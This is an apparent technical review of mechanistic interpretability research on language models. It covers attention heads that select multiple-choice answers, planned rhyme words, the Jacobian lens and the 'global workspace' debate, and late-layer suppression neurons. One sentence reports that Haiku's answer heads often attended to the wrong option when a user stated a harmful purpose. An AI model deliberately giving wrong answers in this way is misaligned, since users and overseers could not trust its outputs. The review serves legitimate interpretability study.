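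where all three logits are for the other prompt's answer. The score is 0 if the change has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the target logit. It was 0.75–0.87 for Llama and 0.38–0.45 for Qwen, depending on how the pair of prompts differed. Moving the mark of correctness thus shifted the model towards the corresponding letter, much as the "correct answer" account of Haiku would predict.

A probe could identify the overall winner at the line break after the last option, but changing that information there had almost no effect on the answer letter. The same kind of change had a large effect at the opening parenthesis just before the answer. An early signal that predicts the answer well may therefore have little direct effect on it.

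### Are "correct answer" features enough?

Correct answer features can't explain every multiple-choice answer. A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, points out that a model sometimes has to process the options before the question. Later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so in general the model can't mark an option as correct at that point. Even when the question comes first, whether an option is correct can depend on the next one, as when the question is which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors.

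Some models still do well when the options come first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct answered 98.6% of a set of easy science questions correctly with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. For three combinations of Llama model and task, the post compares the heads that contributed most directly to the right letter in each format. The heads were nearly the same in both, which suggests that the model uses much the same mechanism for each format.

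However, the same heads could copy the letter in both formats while different features direct their attention. The post says its comparison can't distinguish these cases. Luger and colleagues found something similar when they examined an answer-selection head in Haiku on a wide range of text. The head also helped the model produce sentiment labels and continue a dialogue between two speakers. Its OV circuit always copied content from the attended position, while its QK circuit matched features for relevant content with features for being about to produce that content. Different features were active in each task, but the head's key weights mapped several of them to similar directions.

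Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, although they examined only a few examples and aren't fully convinced. If heads in Llama work the same way, they could use "correct answer" features when the question comes first and some other match between question and option when it comes last, but nobody has shown that they do.

Other results suggest that the stages can fail separately. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) took models' answers from the query–key scores of certain heads rather than the letters' logits, and improved accuracy by up to 16% for LLaMA2-7B. The model had apparently selected some right answers without giving their letters the highest scores. In the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel and colleagues found that when the user stated a harmful purpose, Haiku's "correct answer" features usually still favoured the right option,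 but the answer-selection heads often attended to the wrong one.

### When attention makes the comparison

In some circuits, attention makes the comparison that determines the answer, rather than just retrieving an answer that earlier features have marked as correct. When Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, it answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". In both cases, important inputs came from generic noun features and banana features at "banana", but these features didn't explain why the answers differed.

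The two cases differed in which heads carried the information. When the colour matched "banana", what the researchers call concordance heads attended from the colour to "banana", and their output activated a feature for plausible properties, which led to "Yes". When the two didn't match, discordance heads did so instead, and their output activated a feature for discordant statements, which led to "No".

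To test this, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and activated a "red" one in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could change the answer.

The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23" by comparing a feature at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of 5 with the "5" or "6" in the sum. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that Haiku calculated the right total and then compared it with 23. The model can therefore check a sum using a different mechanism from the lookup features that help it calculate one.

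### What the scores leave out

Splitting up an attention score explains the score for one position, but the attention that position receives also depends on the scores at other positions. In the earlier example with scores of 4, 1 and 1, raising the second score to 4 would cut attention to the first position from 91% to 49% without changing the first score. Liu and Deng make the same point about comparisons based on features' weights. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores at every position, but they have to search by hand for the negative contributions that stop a head from attending elsewhere.

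Attention also depends on position. Many models adjust queries and keys according to how far apart the tokens are, and features of the residual stream don't capture this effect. Kamath and colleagues left it out of their explanation of the Sally prompt, but if the text mentioned several aunts, the model might need position information to choose the most recent name.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for small sets of directions in the query–key space that correspond to recognisable properties, and attributes attention scores to them rather than dividing the scores between trained features.

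A clear explanation of individual examples may not predict new ones. Haiku's tokenizer splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the second part to the first. The feature pairs they examined matched "1" with the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in the same prompt, the strong attention disappeared for years after 1986.

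## Words the model represents before it is time to say them

An attention head can copy "Sally" because the name is already in the prompt. A model can also work out a word at one position and retrieve it several words later, when it needs to say it. Rhyming poetry is a good place to look for this, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead up to it.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

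Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the circuit that produced "rabbit" were at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for rhyme and meaning combining only at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

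In the graph, features at "it" activate features for rhymes with "it" and similar sounds. These rhyme features activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Attention then carries information from the line break to the end of "starving", where "say rabbit" features raise the logit of "rabbit".

The "rabbit" features at the line break have no direct logit effect on the last word of the next line, so they can't directly promote that word as the "say rabbit" features do. They also don't seem to be specialised for planning, since a similar "green" feature found in another poem is active on the word "green" in many kinds of text, including misspellings of it.

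To find out where the plan has its effect, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated the "green" feature at one token after another, each time measuring the probability of a different last word. The change had an effect only at the line break.

The planned word also influences the words that lead up to it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model chose a transition that suited "habit" instead. In other experiments, they let the model rewrite the whole line, and it changed the sentence structure to reach the new last word.

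They then injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line ending in "light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the injected word had overridden the rhyme. One of the published lines with a "rabbit" injection ends in "hare", which would make sense if the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

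The 70% figure measures how often an injected plan works, and a model may plan less often without the injection. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

### What counts as planning

A researcher who can predict a later word from a model's activations hasn't necessarily found a plan. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, its next few numbers are easy to predict, but it doesn't need to plan them. Hanna and Ameisen therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. A model plans if it has a representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions:

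- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to produce a context that the word fits.

If a model already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", and this representation later causes it to output "Austin", that is forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to output "is", which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was. The "rabbit" features meet both conditions because they affect "like" as well as the last word.

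Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest tasks, a short word has to agree with a word the model hasn't said yet. In one, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", because the next word is "accountant". In another, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because the answer is 1. A third task used the Spanish articles "el" and "la", with less success.

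In the circuit of the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting activate features that promote "acc", the beginning of "accountant". These activate "say an" features, which raise the logit of "an". This happens at "is", one token before the model can output "accountant". The features that promote "acc" pass the logit test for output features, but here they help the model choose a different token, "an". Output features can therefore be used to plan a word as well as to output it.

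The models differed mainly on "an", which is less common than "a" in English and in the test. The table shows what models of each size did when "an" was correct.

| Parameters | Choice of article | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.7 billion | Always "a" | Seldom active |
| 4–8 billion | "An" more often as size increases | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14 billion | "An" in more than 80% of cases | Many active in both |

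On the counting task, smaller models (below 14 billion parameters) could work out the number but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

To test whether the planning features matter, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases the models got right and multiplied them by five in cases they got wrong. Removing the features made "an" less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and requires no planning. Boosting random features instead didn't help.

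The "accountant" features seem to promote "an" mostly through other features, rather than by directly raising its logit, and "say an" features are the obvious candidates. When the researchers boosted the planning features while freezing all the others, the effects were much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped. The model may also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case choosing "an" would just be starting to say it, but that explanation works less well for "is 1".

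### Where open models keep the rhyme

The same Qwen models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its circuits usually involved little related to rhyme until the second line was nearly finished. Then "near end of line" features made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with.

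Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line could still change the last word of the second. When the researchers reversed the original rhyme features and inserted those from another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers took the second lines the models had written under steering and removed the last word of each. If the models had been writing towards the new rhyme, these lines should have been easier to complete with that rhyme than the original lines were. They weren't, although the larger models showed a slight trend in that direction.

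A few circuits in the largest model showed signs of planning over short distances. For example, a "say night" feature could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers steered with such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a whole phrase to fit the word. But it was rare for an output to contain the word, make sense and adapt the context to the word.

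In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three model families without training any transcoders. They first used linear probes to predict the rhyming word from activations at the line break. Information about the rhyme became easier to find there as models grew. In Gemma-3, probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the next line, by 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 38 at 27 billion.

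Ma and Rui next tested whether the models use this information. They replaced activations from a prompt whose first line ended in "fright" with those from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear", and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". After one successful replacement, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the share of completions that switched when they replaced the activations in every layer at one position, across five pairs of prompts.

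| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the line break as Haiku had. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the rhyme depended on the rhyme word at the end of the first line in the early layers, then shifted to depending on the line break around layer 30. They traced most of this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Changing what those heads carried from the rhyme word switched the rhyme in 57% of completions. Replacing the whole residual stream vector at the line break switched it in 63% in the best single layer.

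In the other models, the information at the line break had almost no effect. They seem to return to the rhyme word when they need it, as the Qwen circuits also suggest. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, had found something similar. In most open models of up to 30 billion parameters, steering had its effect at the last word of the first line. The Gemma result is also weaker evidence of planning than the "rabbit" experiments, because Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. The model could be storing a sound at the line break without having chosen a word.

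### The Jacobian lens

To find "rabbit" at the line break, researchers needed either a trained set of features or a probe for that word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which can list words the model might say, now or later, from the activations at any layer and position. It works in four steps.

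1. Run the model on a text and take the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to this vector would change the final residual stream vector at position t and at every later position. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the matrices over positions and over a thousand texts. This gives one fixed matrix, J, for each layer.
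4. To examine a new activation, multiply it by J and apply the usual normalisation and unembedding. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

In symbols, the averaged Jacobian is

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

and the readout for an activation h_ℓ is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where E is the average over texts and positions, and W_U is the unembedding matrix.

The logit lens leaves out J, so it assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and the unembedding uses the first to score "His" and the second to score "rabbit". For a middle-layer activation of (1, 0), the logit lens gives "His" a score of 1 and "rabbit" a score of 0. But if J turns (1, 0) into (0.1, 0.9), the J-lens ranks "rabbit" first.

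The average over texts matters because the Jacobian for a single text would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with how the model is using it in that text. The average over later positions lets the lens pick up words that aren't due yet. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda (2026) points out that averaging over later positions accounts for most of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens in the paper's tests. Versions of the J-lens that considered only one position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

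An earlier method, the tuned lens, also uses a linear map for each layer, but researchers train the map to match the model's final prediction, so the lens tends to skip to the answer. On a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from the middle layers onwards. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Through most of the model, the J-lens is worse than both other lenses at predicting the next token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they want to find words the model is using without saying them.

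Two later papers analyse what the lens measures. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the lens's output as an average over expected future readouts, which it separates into predictions for the near future and predictions of a few concepts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours "coherent features", directions whose effects grow consistently as they pass through the model. The model may therefore still represent a word in some other form when the word is missing from the list.

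### Unspoken words in the middle layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues repeated the poem experiment on Sonnet 4.5 with the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "fight" and "light" directions, the model ended the line with "morning light", so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

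Other words in the middle layers never reach the output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider but output "8". The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used "spider" before it had worked out "8", and that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" direction already contained some of "8".

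Another experiment distinguished between a model being able to say a word and being likely to say it next. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the "lightning" direction while it was reading the prompt. The model said "lightning" when it named the thought, but not earlier in its reply. An active "say lightning" feature would have raised the word's logit immediately.

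The model doesn't always use the words that appear in the J-lens. When it read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared there. Swapping it for "French" made the model say the passage was in French, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

### The switch to the next token

The middle and final layers differ most clearly when the model has to think about one thing and write another. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". Partway through that word, the middle layers gave "orange" and sometimes "lemon". In the last few layers, the top token changed to "edly", the rest of the word.

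Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call these last layers the motor regime, because J-lens directions there drive the output the model is about to produce. They call the middle range the workspace, after a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100 by depth, so L38 is 38% of the way through the model. The workspace runs from about L38 to L92. The table summarises the measurements behind these boundaries.

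| Measurement | Before about L38 | About L38 to L92 | After about L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's predicted next token | Almost never | Slowly increasing | Increases steeply |
| Kurtosis of the lens's scores, which is high when a few tokens stand out | Near the value for random scores | High | Falls |
| How often the same token stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | Highest | Falls towards chance |
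| Share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens directions span | Small | Large | Larger still |

Part of this pattern is inevitable, because less computation remains for J to represent as ℓ approaches the last layer. The J-lens therefore turns into the logit lens, and both must show the next token. How late and how abruptly the change happens is more informative. In the middle layers, the top word tends to persist across several positions, as a topic or plan would, but in the last layers it changes from token to token, as the text does.

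Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, was persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens can find some of them. Nanda was less convinced by the details of how this memory is organised, and expected the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. Nanda and two junior researchers tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the results, but the layers divided less cleanly, and the workspace looked like two or three overlapping bands instead of one. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda thought this might be because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate word. Nanda suspected that the questions were too easy and used pairs with closely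 related directions, such as France and Paris.

The lower boundary has some support from a measurement that doesn't use the J-lens. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, objected that an early draft hadn't shown "ignition", the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues responded with a new experiment in which they blended the embeddings of two country names. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the blend. From about L38, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other.

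Dehaene and Naccache also thought the workspace's capacity looked high, because about 25 J-lens directions were active at a time, while people can hold only three or four items in working memory. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues then tested the model on lists of unrelated words and found only about six of the words in the workspace at any point, with one or two in any single layer. Many of the 25 directions may therefore represent different words for the same idea. Dehaene and Naccache still note that the brain keeps its workspace active through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge this difference but suggest that passing through many layers might serve a similar purpose.

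The upper boundary of the supposed workspace is less certain. In one experiment, a sentence implied a concept without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre to imply France. One task was to name the implied country, and the other was to name any other country. When the researchers removed the "France" direction between L75 and L92, the model became less likely to say "France" in both tasks. When they removed it between L38 and L54, the model could still name France when asked to, but it said "France" about five times as often when it had to name another country. The early representation seems to help the model keep track of which word to avoid, while the late one works more like an intention to say it. Yet L75 to L92 is within the supposed workspace, so directions there can push the model towards a word before the motor regime begins.

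Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they set this boundary partly after seeing the results and have no principled definition of the difference between workspace and motor representations. The lens alone can't provide one, because it scores a word by the model's tendency to say it now or later. In the rabbit poem, it could therefore list "rabbit" both at the line break and at the end of "starving". An attribution graph can distinguish these cases because it shows whether a feature reaches the "rabbit" logit directly or must first activate a "say rabbit" feature.

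## Promotion and suppression in the final layers

After a "say rabbit" feature raises the logit of "rabbit", several layers often remain, and units in those layers can lower the logit again. In many models, the last few layers contain more neurons that lower the logits of particular tokens than neurons that raise them, which suggests that "say X" features are not literally the last step before the output.

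### Four stages of inference

This pattern is part of a general account of what language models do at each depth. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed single layers from a range of models or swapped neighbouring ones. The models typically kept 72–95% of their original next-token accuracy, which suggests that neighbouring layers do similar work. But removing or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions of every model, and swapping the last two layers did the same in some models. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of processing based on these and other measurements.

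| Stage | What the layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features for meaning | Probes for the sense of a word do best, but the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear, and the logit lens shows fewer likely tokens |
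| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that are no longer useful | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and MLP outputs get larger |

To locate the last two stages, Lad and colleagues sorted neurons by their effects on the vocabulary, using the kurtosis and skew tests that Gurnee and colleagues introduced. Across 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through. They became rarer in the last tenth of the layers, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. The peak is at roughly the same depth as the "say DA_" and "say DAG" features in the acronym circuit, which were in layers 15 and 16 of 18. It is also slightly before the motor regime in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which starts about 92% of the way through.

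Gurnee and colleagues found that the five GPT-2 models they compared switched suddenly from promotion to suppression, all at nearly the same depth. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which might have produced the pattern artificially, but the results were largely the same in five models from the open Pythia family. The researchers concluded that a model first makes positive predictions and then sharpens or recalibrates them.

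The neuron counts come from the models' weights, so a neuron that is rarely active counts as much as one that is always active. Lad and colleagues provide some evidence that the neurons matter in running models. They found that the logit lens approached the final prediction fastest where prediction neurons became common. But this is only a correlation, and other units in the same layers could be responsible. The damage from swapping the last two layers shows that their order matters in some models, but it doesn't show that suppression neurons are the reason.

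### Gated neurons

The counts are harder to interpret for the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families because their gated neurons can promote a set of tokens in one text and suppress the same set in another.

Gerstner and Schütze avoid this problem by comparing what a neuron detects with what it adds to the residual stream. A gated neuron has two input vectors. One controls how far the gate opens, and the other measures how strongly some direction is present. Call that strength p and the gate's value g, and let c be the cosine similarity between the second input vector and the output vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. If both vectors have length 1, and we leave out the rescaling of the input, the strength of the direction after the neuron has acted is

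p′ = p + g p c = p (1 + g c)

With g = 0.4, the neuron weakens the direction by 20% when c = −0.5 and strengthens it by 20% when c = 0.5, whether p is positive or negative. The sign of c therefore determines whether the neuron strengthens or weakens the direction when its gate is open, even though the sign of its activation varies.

In all 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, the median of c was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last few. In Llama-3.2-3B, about half the neurons in layers 7 to 11 had an output vector clearly related to a direction they detected, and most of these neurons strengthened that direction. A distinct group of neurons that weaken what they detect appeared only in the last three layers, 25 to 27.

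This is good evidence that late layers in newer models tend to reduce directions already present in the residual stream, but weaker evidence that they reduce the logits of candidate tokens, since a direction can represent something other than a token. Some late neurons still promote tokens. For example, one in layer 28 of OLMo-7B, an open model, detects a prediction of "review" and strengthens it.

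Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the depletion neurons in the last layers carry out residual sharpening, but they left it to future work to test this by removing the neurons. The pattern also differs in older models. In GPT-2, neurons that weaken what they detect are mostly in the earlier layers, even though neurons that suppress sets of tokens are most common in the last layers.

### Models that repeat their layers

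A looped model runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, which makes it a useful test of whether output units have to come last. Some looped models also have separate layers before the block (the prelude) and after it (the coda).

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, asked whether the stages stretch across all the loops or repeat within each one. They measured how widely attention was spread at each layer and compared the profile of each loop with that of an ordinary model. The average correlation was 0.89 for a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use loops, 0.81 for Parcae and 0.47 for Ouro. In these models, each loop resembled a complete pass through an ordinary model. Huginn was an exception, at −0.24, possibly because it rescales the residual stream at every layer.

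These correlations concern attention, so they are only indirect evidence about output features. The location of prediction and suppression neurons is more relevant. In most of the looped models, these neurons tend to be in the coda, which runs only once. Ouro has no coda, so these neurons are in its repeated block. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and normally runs them four times, so a neuron in the last layer of the first loop has 72 more layers after it.

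Blayney and colleagues also applied the logit lens to Ouro's answers to multiple-choice science questions. Within each later loop, accuracy fell and then rose again. The early layers seem to convert the residual stream from a form suited to predicting the next token back into one suited to further processing, so promoting a token can be an intermediate step in Ouro. Results from the other looped models suggest that training tends to put such neurons near the output when a model has separate final layers.

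### Late features that lower the answer's logit

Lindsey and colleagues found features that suppress the answer itself. On the Dallas prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "say Austin" features and a late feature that is typically active just before "Austin" but strongly lowers its logit. A similar feature for "rabbit" is active on the rabbit poem. Strangely, it lowers the logit of "rabbit" but raises those of its pieces, "ra" and "bit".

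They often see these features, but only in late layers, and tentatively call them confidence reduction features. They suspect that the features regulate the model's confidence in its output, but they don't know exactly what the features do or why there are so many.

The Haiku features are probably not just an artifact of the transcoder, because the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied also tend to be active just before the tokens they suppress. Those neurons lower the logits of whole classes of tokens, such as years, while the Haiku features can target a single word.

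An experiment by Lad and colleagues also links suppression neurons to the tokens that follow. They trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better still. However, a probe can use a neuron that is usually inactive before "-ing" just as well as one that is usually active, so the result doesn't show whether the suppression neurons were more or less active before "-ing".

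### Why lower the logit of a likely token?

It may seem odd that training would produce a feature that makes the right answer less likely. But training minimises the model's average loss, which for one token is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. This formula penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose that, in a certain kind of text, the model gives "Austin" a probability of 95%, but "Austin" follows only 80% of the time. For simplicity, suppose that there is only one other possible token. A feature that lowers the logit of "Austin" by about 1.56 would reduce its probability to 80%.

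| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Austin" | 95% | 80% |
| Loss when "Austin" follows | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Loss when the other token follows | 3.00 | 1.61 |
| Average loss | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Average probability of the token that follows | 77% | 68% |

The feature makes the prediction worse four times out of five, but it lowers the average loss because it greatly reduces the loss from occasional mistakes.

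Better calibration is one of three explanations that fit some of the evidence about late suppression. They differ on when a suppressing unit should be active and what removing it would do.

| Explanation | When the unit should be active | What removing it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating confidence | The suppressed token is likely but uncertain | Make the model overconfident and increase the loss |
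| Removing rivals | Another token is about to follow | Make wrong candidates more likely |
| Correcting overshoot | Earlier units have promoted the token too strongly | Leave the token's logit too high |

Suppression neurons are active before the tokens they suppress, which counts against the idea that they mainly remove rival tokens. A neuron that lowers the logits of all years by the same amount can't help the model choose between 1970 and 1971, because their relative odds stay the same. It can only shift probability from years to other tokens.

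The same finding fits both of the other explanations, because a token that earlier units promote strongly is usually a likely next token. Researchers could distinguish between them by weakening the earlier units and checking whether the suppressing unit weakens too. Suppose, for illustration, that the "say Austin" features add 4 to a logit and a suppressing feature subtracts 1, for a net gain of 3. Researchers then halve the "say Austin" contribution to 2. If the suppressing feature responds to the size of that contribution, it might now subtract only 0.5, for a net gain of 1.5. If it responds to some other sign of uncertainty, it might still subtract 1, for a net gain of 1.

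If suppression weakens when promotion does, the model would also be harder to damage. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons might help explain self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate when researchers disable an earlier part.

### Evidence for each explanation

Some attention heads fit the overshoot explanation closely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes later heads that suppress a token when components in earlier layers predict it and it already appears in the text. For example, if earlier heads copied "Sally" from the start of a story and predicted it too strongly, a later head could reduce its logit.

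McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression reduces the model's loss. Overshoot correction and calibration may therefore describe the same mechanism, in which overshoot activates the heads and training favours them because they improve calibration. Late depletion neurons could work similarly, since they weaken a direction that is already present.

Some late neurons also seem to suppress competing tokens. Gerstner and Schütze describe a depletion neuron in layer 31 of OLMo-7B that often lowers the logit of "again". Its strongest positive activations tend to be on punctuation before "meanwhile" or "instead", and they think it may stop the model from predicting the relatively similar word "again" there. But on words such as "once", where "again" is plausible, its activation can be weakly negative, which raises the logit of "again". The researchers chose their examples partly for clarity,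 so this one shows that late neurons can suppress competing tokens, but not how common this is.

The explanations also differ in how they should affect the spread of predictions in the last layers. Removing rivals should concentrate the probability on fewer tokens, while reducing confidence in the leading token should usually spread it out. Lad and colleagues found that predictions usually narrowed towards the end, but in some Pythia models they sometimes spread out in the last layers, as if the model were reducing excessive confidence.

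However, suppression neurons may not be the cause, because the entropy neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found can also spread out the predictions. They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output vector points almost the opposite way, and raising its activation made the predictions sharper. These two neurons adjust the model's confidence in all tokens at once, whereas a suppression feature can reduce its confidence in "Austin" alone. This would be useful if the model is overconfident only about certain words.

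### The last MLP of GPT-2 Small

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) measured the effect of removing suppressing neurons from the last MLP of GPT-2 Small. Balogh identified 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as having roles clear enough to name. Ten of these mainly suppress wrong candidates, although some also help complete words that the tokenizer has split. Another five push the prediction towards common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas.

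Balogh set each group to zero and measured the change in perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, on about 205,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Removing the ten suppressing neurons increased perplexity from 31.79 to 32.20, or 1.3%. Removing the five that promote common words increased it by only 0.2%, even though they contributed more than twice as much to the size of the layer's output when this group of mechanisms was active. These results support the idea that some final-layer suppression improves predictions by making competing tokens less likely, but the effect is small, and part of it may come from completing words that are split across tokens.

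The layer's overall behavior depends on how predictable the text is. Balogh measures this with seven "consensus" neurons. Each is active on most tokens and responds to a different property of ordinary text. The table compares the probability of the correct next token with and without the layer's contribution, for selected numbers of active consensus neurons.

| Consensus neurons active | Number of tokens | Average change in the correct token's probability |
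|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +0.187 |
| 2 | 3,051 | +0.045 |
| 4 | 12,617 | +0.014 |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.004 |
| 7 | 77,950 | −0.020 |

When few consensus neurons are active, the layer makes the correct token more likely. When five or more are active, as they are for 89% of the tokens, it makes the correct token slightly less likely on average. Balogh suggests that skipping the layer in these cases could save computation and improve the predictions.

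But predictions can improve even when the average probability of the correct token falls. In the "Austin" example, this probability fell from 77% to 68% while the loss improved. The same could be true here, since the layer lowers the correct token's probability mostly in predictable text, where a model is most likely to be overconfident. With all seven consensus neurons active, the layer moved the correct token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times. Accuracy therefore rose by about 5 percentage points while the average probability fell.

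Measuring the loss with and without the layer at each level of consensus would show which interpretation is right. Balogh found that when consensus was high, removing the five neurons that promote common words improved perplexity by 0.4%, which favours the interpretation that this part of the layer is harmful.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to larger models. GPT-2 Small has only 124 million parameters, and Balogh found no comparable arrangement in its 11 earlier layers. Balogh predicts that deeper models will have a similar arrangement in their last MLP.

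### Suppression in early layers

Suppression also occurs before the final layers. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found an early form of it in OPT, Meta's family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They searched the first half of each model for neurons that detect a particular token or a few variants of it. To count as a detector, a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens was present, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons.

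More than 80% of these neurons add a vector that points away from the unembedding vectors of the tokens that activate them. For example, a neuron in layer 5 activates on "weather", lowers the score of "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions". Similarly, a neuron in layer 10 activates on "school", lowers its score and raises the scores of words such as "girl", "boy" and "district".

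Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing information about the current word while the model converts its representation into a prediction of the next one. The "weather" neuron lowers the logit of a word that the model has just read, whereas a late "Austin" suppression feature lowers the logit of a word that the model is about to say. The two functions can overlap, because a representation of the current word that stayed in the residual stream might raise that word's logit and cause the model to repeat it.

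### Early features that affect the output directly

The "weather" neuron also shows that promotion can start early. "Patterns" and "conditions" are common words after "weather", so a neuron can promote them based on that word alone. Later layers can then strengthen or override this effect.

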